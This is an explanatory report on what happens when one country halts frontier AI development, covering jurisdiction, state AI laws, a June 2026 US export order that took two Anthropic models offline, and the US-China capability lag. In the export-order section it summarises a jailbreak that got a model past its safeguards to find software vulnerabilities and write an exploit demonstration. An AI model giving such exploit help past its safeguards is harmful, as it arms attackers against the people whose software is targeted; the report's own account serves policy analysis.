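# What happens abroad when one country halts frontier AI development

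## How a national halt would work and where its authority ends

A national halt on frontier AI is an order or law in one country that stops developers from training, using or releasing the most capable current AI models. The danger that prompts a halt may be the same everywhere, but the halt binds only the people and companies that the country's government can reach, and developers elsewhere may carry on.

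Suppose a developer in California tests a new model and finds that it can break into the control systems of a power grid without human help. The US government orders every developer under its jurisdiction to stop training models at or above that level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must comply. The order does not apply to DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Mistral AI in Paris or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which also train large models. Whether they are a year away from the same capability or very close to it, they remain free to continue.

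Even at home, a rule against training has to rest on something a developer can count in advance, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes. The number of operations is only a rough measure of capability, so a lab with a more efficient method could build a model with the prohibited capabilities while staying below the threshold.

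### Training, internal use and release

A halt on training stops the development of new models but leaves existing ones in use. The developer can still sell its current model, and its staff can still use that model to write code and plan experiments for when the halt ends. Foreign labs gain time to train models that match and then surpass the halted developer's. While the leader's models remain on sale, foreign labs can also learn from them through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

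Internal use is harder to see. A company can use a model for months before releasing it to customers, and the model may do much of the company's research in that time. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, recently reviewed internal data at Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A halt on internal use would take that help away from US labs, while labs abroad would keep whatever help their own models provide. The halted model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would also remain on a server, where a thief could copy them.

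If the government stops only release, research inside the company continues, and the gap between its best private model and the public ones may widen. Foreign labs can then win customers. A bank in Singapore that cannot buy the new American model may buy a Chinese or French one, and its fees help pay for the next foreign training run. But foreign labs cannot distil a model they cannot query, so a halt on release prevents distillation that a halt on training alone would allow.

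Anthropic has voluntarily held back all three activities, at least in part. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports paused launches and an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained frontier model for research on its successors. The wait applies only to that kind of internal use. A government would have to draw similar lines, which companies' lawyers would scrutinize.

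### The legal bases for acting abroad

Under international law, a state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a recognised link to that conduct, but its officials may not enforce those rules in another country without that country's consent.

Territory is the least disputed basis for a country's legal authority. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", as Cooley quotes it. On the same principle, a federal halt could stop a Chinese company from training in a Virginia data centre, but it would have weaker authority over a Californian company that trains in Norway.

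The government would base its authority over that company on nationality. The United States already taxes its citizens wherever they live, and it could forbid an American engineer from working on a training run in Abu Dhabi. Companies are harder to control this way than citizens, because a subsidiary incorporated in Ireland is ordinarily an Irish company in law, even when a Californian parent owns all of it.

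A state may also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that affects its territory. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), a US appeals court applied American antitrust law to an agreement that foreign producers had made abroad, because they meant it to affect imports into the United States and it did. A foreign AI model sold to American customers would fit this reasoning fairly well, and the EU AI Act similarly binds foreign providers once they place a model on the EU market. The reasoning is hard to apply to a model that a foreign lab trains and keeps to itself, because the model's effect on the United States is a risk of harm, and most governments would resist the idea that a risk alone gives the United States authority over a foreign lab.

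The most contested claim is that a state may control an item wherever it goes. Under US export rules, a French firm needs a US licence to resell certain American-made chips to a third country, even though the seller, the buyer and the chips are all outside the United States. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. European governments called this a breach of international law, some told their firms to honour the contracts, and the administration withdrew the measure within months. The US Commerce Department used export controls again in June 2026, against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

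American courts also presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), foreign investors who had bought the bank's shares on an Australian exchange sued over alleged deception at its Florida subsidiary. The Supreme Court held that the main US provision on securities fraud did not cover their purchases. General words such as "any person" do not overcome the presumption, so Congress would have to write it into the statute if it wanted a halt to cover American companies' training runs in Norway.

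A foreign lab with American customers, investors or chip suppliers may obey a US order to avoid losing them, even though US marshals could not serve the order on it. A lab without any of these ties can ignore the order.

### What could trigger a halt today

In 2023, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, set out a detailed proposal for tying pauses to test results. Calls earlier that year for a general moratorium on frontier training had not been linked to what any model could do. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause whenever one fails. The developer of the failed model stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to those already deployed and publishes no related research. Other developers are notified and do the same. Work resumes once the developers have analysed the capability and met certain safety thresholds.

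Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, sign up with a shared auditor who notifies all of them when one model fails, or be required by law to pause. Only the legal requirement can compel an unwilling company, but it is also the only version limited by national borders, since a lab in Paris can sign an auditor's contract as easily as one in San Francisco. Competing companies that agree to stop work together may violate antitrust law.

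The paper sets no threshold for failure and no test of when two models are "similar", and the number of companies a halt covers would depend on both. In an expert survey that the paper cites, however, 93% of 51 respondents supported the principle, agreeing that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

No US or EU law in force would automatically halt the whole industry after such a finding. The frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to disclose and report. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline instead of 15 days.

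New York came closest to a legal brake on frontier AI. The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendments removed that prohibition, along with a yearly independent audit. Under the amended law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but it can meet both requirements however dangerous its model is.

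Illinois restored the audit requirement in a law signed on 6 July 2026, the first in the country to require an audit every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit and framework duties begin only in January 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the other duties as transparency reports, risk summaries and incident reports, and lists no power to order a stop. This fits the finding in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* that modest state bills close to existing industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed.

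These laws could still give a government information to act on, though perhaps slowly. The power-grid test in the opening example harmed nobody, so it might not count as an incident. California would then learn of it from the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that large developers submit, every three months by default, under the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Those summaries go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That procedure would not alert rival developers at home or abroad, and coordinated pausing depends on their being alerted.

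In a federal executive order of 2 June 2026, the president asked developers to give the government early access to new models. The Center for American Progress notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of their development or release. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The Institute for Law & AI objects that the government has been using powers that were not designed for anything like frontier AI, without giving the company concerned due process.

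Bills in Congress would give the government specific authority to halt AI development. The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict an individual company's AI development if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "superintelligent" AI permanently and pause all advanced development until federal rules exist. This would be a full national halt, and no test result would be needed to start it.

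### Amodei's proposal to block training

Amodei (2026) announced the training delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay about legislation. He names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. Under the last, he calls for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

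The notable addition is the word "training". In June 2026 Anthropic had proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety, in which government could block or reverse deployments that fail a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The November version would apply earlier, requiring a risk assessment each time developers start developing a model or deploy one internally, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026). Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor. The proposal therefore covers all three objects of a halt.

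Amodei's domestic plan would block only models that lack adequate safeguards, so a competitor with better safeguards could presumably train past the same threshold. In that respect, the plan is narrower than coordinated pausing. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he pairs his plan with export controls and safety talks aimed at China.

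Critics doubt both the mechanism and the sponsor. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), argue that nobody can yet reliably determine a model's dangers, so case-by-case approval would give companies little more than a stamp of approval. This is a serious objection to any halt triggered by a failed test, because a dangerous model that wrongly passed would not trigger it. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi follows AI policy, similarly expects companies to game risk reports unless someone outside can judge them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft of October 2026 that would have let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

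### Leakage and relocation

Whichever activity a government halts, others may take up some of it abroad, and the share they take up is called leakage. If a US order cancels ten large training runs and foreign labs start three that they would not otherwise have started, leakage is 30%. Runs that those labs had planned anyway do not count as leakage, but they determine how soon someone abroad passes the halted level. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

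Relocation means that the same actor moves the activity abroad, for example when a Californian developer shifts its cancelled run to a data centre in Norway. The remedy depends on who carries out the activity, because a government can pursue its own company abroad through nationality, but to restrain a foreign rival it needs some hold over the rival's market or supplies.

A national halt can shift AI work abroad in several ways. Rival labs there may expand to fill the gap. A developer may move its computing abroad by building data centres or renting chips through a cloud service. Renting can take days, while a new data centre takes years. Researchers may leave for employers whom the order does not bind, taking knowledge that customs inspections cannot detect. Customers may switch to foreign models and stay with them after the halt ends.

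Released weights are a different problem because anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it and train it further on their own machines, wherever they are. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers restrict access to similar models already in use, but Alaga and Schuett concede that this is impossible once a developer has published the weights. They therefore want participating developers to keep frontier weights private from the start.

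## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Within hours nobody could use them, including Americans, and the order remained in force for 18 days. The order worked much like a national halt on release, except that it applied to one company and relied on export law.

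### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

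Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the company not to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes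 to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by lawyers who represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept selling its older ones.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the order, and whether his department had judged other companies' models by the same standard. They requested answers by 26 June.

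On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of government-approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first.

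Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for current and future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The Spencer Fane lawyers note that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

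### How one letter imposed the ban

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An exporter can usually check a public list to see whether its product needs a licence. But BIS may also inform a single company by letter that it needs one. This "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments first.

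BIS had sent these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A ban covering every foreign national was new, as was applying one to an AI model. Earlier export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips. The Biden administration had written a rule to control model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as a novel claim of authority over both the model and access to it.

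Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to the text on the BIS website, officials review these applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement came close to a ban.

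The legal provision behind the order concerns named countries, but the order also cut off Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of provision odd for this reason. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Toronto, and that a company unable to check nationality cannot keep him out. That argument might justify a broad ban on Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, but it is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had chosen its few users.

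The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required. However, the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of the order and that an is-informed letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The four House members had asked Lutnick about this point. If Kessler is right, the department can control a model first and decide later whether it belongs to a class of technology that needs controls.

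### Whether using a model counts as an export

Both grounds apply only to exports and similar transfers, so Lutnick had to treat access to a model as such a transfer. For foreigners inside the United States, he relied on the deemed export rule, which says that a company releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country has exported it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled model's weights in San Francisco, the law may treat her employer as having exported them to India. The rule does not cover a colleague with a green card, because permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

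Weights fit this rule well, but customers never receive them. When a solicitor in Toronto types a question, Fable 5 processes it on a server that Anthropic controls and returns only the answer. Software companies use the model in the same way, except that their programs send the requests through an interface called an API.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had treated similar services as outside export law for 17 years. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, a check that Anthropic lacked in June 2026.

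In a 2011 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that a foreign national could maintain a cloud company's servers without receiving a deemed export of the customers' data, although access to other controlled technology might still need a licence, according to a summary in Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concludes that no export of software takes place when customers use a program on a remote server without downloading it.

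All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and Mayer Brown says companies across the industry relied on them. The House also seems to have thought that BIS lacked power over remote use, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export controls.

The 2014 opinion does leave Commerce a possible argument, because BIS added that there "may be export of technology" even where there is no export of software. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains how this could apply to a chatbot. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might count as technology, and Anthropic would have exported it by sending it. But Lutnick restricted the models as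 a whole, and the Harvard Law Review points out that he did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.

Commerce could also argue that access to Fable 5 permits distillation and so may eventually give away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release. This argument is persuasive for foreigners in the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an ordinary export.

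Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and employed developers who worked from Canada. It argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also claimed that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials, which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions.

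*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* ended without a ruling on any of this because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's own lawyers. The department's theory is therefore untested, and BIS can use it again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before releasing a model.

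### Whom the order stopped

Lutnick's order was about foreigners, but it also cut off Americans using Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company that had verified every customer's nationality could have complied and kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need such checks. If they introduce them, a future export order will be less disruptive at home, but it will also be less useful to a government that wants to stop everyone from using a dangerous model.

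The order also bound only Anthropic. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers, but at the government's request rather than under an export order. Chinese labs received neither an order nor a request. In a test by Anthropic, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. If that test was sound, an attacker could have gotten the help described in Amazon's report from Kimi at any point during the 18 days. Meanwhile some defenders lost a tool, and Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

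The order did not ban training. Lutnick required a licence for exports and transfers, and an American engineer who trains a model on a computer in Virginia is not exporting anything. Anthropic trained its new classifier while the order was in force, so at least some training continued. The company did not mention a pause in training or research in either of its statements on the episode.

Foreign staff, by contrast, lost access to both models on 12 June and could not lawfully use either to write code or run experiments for two weeks. Lutnick let them use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, which probably restored most of what a researcher would need, since both are the same underlying model. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Anthropic has given no figure for the work it lost. The order therefore stopped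 all release for a time, but only some internal use.

In the *Lawfare* essay *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the engineers at American labs out of their own flagship models, because as much as 70% of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. But many people born abroad are now American citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them. The share of Anthropic's engineers who lost access must therefore have been smaller, perhaps much smaller, than the share born abroad.

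### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his first letter. The fullest account of the government's case came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whom Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were the last resort. Kessler later told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments were done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

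Anthropic disputed this on the night of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow, amounting to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's later tests support that description. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

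Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but they are specific enough for others to check. They suggest that Amazon's researchers had obtained only what an attacker could get elsewhere, though they do not rule out that someone could have extended the technique. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a foundation, so a jailbreak that removed most of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government could reasonably have feared such a jailbreak on 12 June, but the case for keeping Fable 5 offline became much weaker once less capable models had reproduced everything in the report.

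Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks and that withdrawing a model for each one would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. The lack of such a process looked worse because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. A foreign government would have had little reason to impose a similar halt, because the letter was confidential, no evidence had been published and a political motive was plausible.

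### What happened abroad within days

On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone may download and run on their own machines. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that all three were responses to the order rather than coincidences.

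The timing makes a strong version of that claim hard to believe. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 am Beijing time on 13 June, the date Graylin and Rosenwasser give for Z.ai's release. Nobody trains a large model in a day, so GLM-5.2 must already have been finished or nearly finished. Z.ai may have brought the launch forward or rewritten its announcement to stress access without borders, but outsiders could not tell that apart from a launch already planned for that weekend. The same doubt applies to Rio's model. Adapting Qwen takes less work than training a model from scratch, but a day or two is still very little time for a city government to do it.

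Sakana's slogan is better evidence. It refers directly to export controls, so the lab was at least marketing Fugu Ultra to customers who feared another American order. But to show that the order changed when any of these models came out, Graylin and Rosenwasser would need release plans from before 12 June, and they cite none.

Their usage figures have a similar weakness. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that change could have happened before June. A proper test would follow Fable 5's customers day by day to see where they went on 13 June and whether they came back in July. Many probably switched to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which both remained available, and switching between American models does not add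 to leakage.

The episode is better evidence of how quickly a halt and the foreign response to it can happen. The US government cut off users' access to a commercial model in one evening, and foreign suppliers were offering alternatives before the weekend ended. Customers who use a model through an API can often switch suppliers quickly, so a halt on release could send business abroad almost at once, although nobody has yet measured how much was lost in June.

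The 18 days without access to two models cannot show how much AI development would leak to other countries during a halt. The order cancelled no training runs that a foreign lab could have replaced. It was also too short for a rival to raise money, build a data centre and train a new model in response, or for many researchers to take jobs abroad. A two-year halt would give them time to do so.

The order's more lasting effect may come through contracts. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it showed foreign governments and businesses that they can lose access to American AI overnight. They note that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has urged customers to use open-weight models they can control. Lawyers at Spencer Fane now suggest that companies require their AI suppliers to show they can switch to a substitute model. Customers who follow that advice will have a substitute ready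 before any further order, and some of those substitutes will be Chinese.

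## Whether Chinese labs would keep advancing during a US slowdown

Opponents of a US halt say that Chinese labs would carry on and take the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the US cannot have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. David Sacks put the US lead at "only six to nine months", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to itself in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy so that a decision to pause would depend on its lead over competitors.

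This argument assumes that Chinese labs would move at much the same speed whatever American labs did. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis disputing that. It concludes that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to following American ones, so a US slowdown would slow them too, and the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. The analysis covers limits on computing and on automated research, and longer waits before release, but not a complete halt on training, which would put the American lead at much greater risk.

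### How far behind Chinese models are

The most careful measurements come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and works out how long ago the first better US model came out, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month figure dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

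Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the measure works. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google had already passed that score on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, so Kimi was five months behind at release. The lag then grows by a day each day until a Chinese lab releases a model that scores higher.

The scores are uncertain: Kimi's plausible range is 148 to 159 and Gemini's is 151 to 161, so the two models may have been equally capable. Much of the difference between Epoch AI's seven-month estimate and a shorter one it published in 2026 comes from how it treats such near-ties. The shorter estimate put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. For this estimate, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed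 model in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months.

The remaining month could easily come from the choice of models and dates. The seven-month average includes the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, and the open-weight group includes non-Chinese models, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The two figures are therefore weak evidence that Chinese labs sped up in 2026.

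Both figures probably understate the American lead. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that the leading closed labs do not always release their best models. The ChinaTalk article would add about two months because US companies often keep new models in-house for a while, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the lag nine months, although the article's headline estimate remains six to seven.

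Other estimates are close to Epoch's. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, in a study that covered only cyber tasks, estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Chris McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint US and UK government assessment put Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Global Times cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, but that is a difference in performance, not time, and a small difference in scores can take months to close.

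### What computing power and distillation contribute

These lags are for Chinese labs that can learn from American models. To estimate how far behind they would be if they couldn't, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

According to ChinaTalk, IFP puts the computing power of the top US labs at roughly 16 times that of the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP estimates that this advantage alone should put US labs about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China, using limited evidence that includes experiments by DeepSeek. The remaining lag of 6.5 months is close to what Epoch observes.

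Sixteen is four doublings, so IFP's figures imply that each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. Other conversions give different answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth roughly 14 to 29 months, and Chinese labs would have to be making up as much as 22 months of that through distillation, better algorithms or something else.

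Saif Khan, a technology policy researcher, also estimates that Chinese labs' lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But Khan co-wrote IFP's work on slowing AI, so his estimate may not be independent of IFP's.

Distillation lets Chinese labs skip some of the most expensive work in AI. The Hindustan Times article reports that American companies spend more than half their computing on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from those that succeed. A lab that trains its own model on the finished model's answers can teach it some of the same skills without repeating all those attempts.

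DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This is good evidence that distillation can improve a small model cheaply. It is weaker evidence about how close distillation could bring a Chinese lab's largest model to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which is what IFP needs to estimate.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk reports that one campaign, by Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. These skills are especially useful to a lab trying to catch up, because AI research consists largely of writing and testing code.

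ChinaTalk prefers the cycling term "drafting" for everything a follower gains from a leader. Besides distillation, it includes theft, published methods, gossip among researchers, and cheaper training material. Frontier labs pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely and cheaply some months later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* likewise attributes part of the lag to Chinese labs waiting for exclusive deals to end. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than IFP's figure of 6.5 months.

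### How long catching up would take

Suppose that Chinese labs are L months behind when a slowdown begins. American labs then advance at speed s and Chinese labs at speed r, where 1 is today's American pace. After t months, the gap is:

L − (r − s)t

If Chinese labs are seven months behind, as Epoch estimates, and US labs halt completely (s = 0), Chinese labs would catch up in seven months at today's American pace (r = 1) or in 14 months at half that pace (r = 0.5). The speeds here and in the table are assumptions, since nobody has observed Chinese labs during a long US halt.

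| US speed (s) | Chinese speed (r) | Time to close a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 months |
| 0 | 0.5 | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The gap stays at seven months |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | The gap grows |

If the real lag is nine months, as ChinaTalk's author believes, the first two times become nine and 18 months.

Epoch's lag measures how long ago American labs had the capability that Chinese labs have now. Predicting the effect of a halt requires the forward-looking gap, which is the time Chinese labs would take to reach today's American level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes between the two. They are equal only if r is 1.

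IFP's estimates imply that r would average roughly 0.5 until Chinese labs reached the halted American level. They would start 6.5 months behind, but if computing alone would put them 13 months behind, catching up without any more drafting would take about 13 months. Once they had made up for the loss of drafting, r could return to 1 if their computing and their supply of new ideas kept growing at the old rate. A lab whose computing grows as fast as the leader's advances just as fast, staying a fixed number of months behind.

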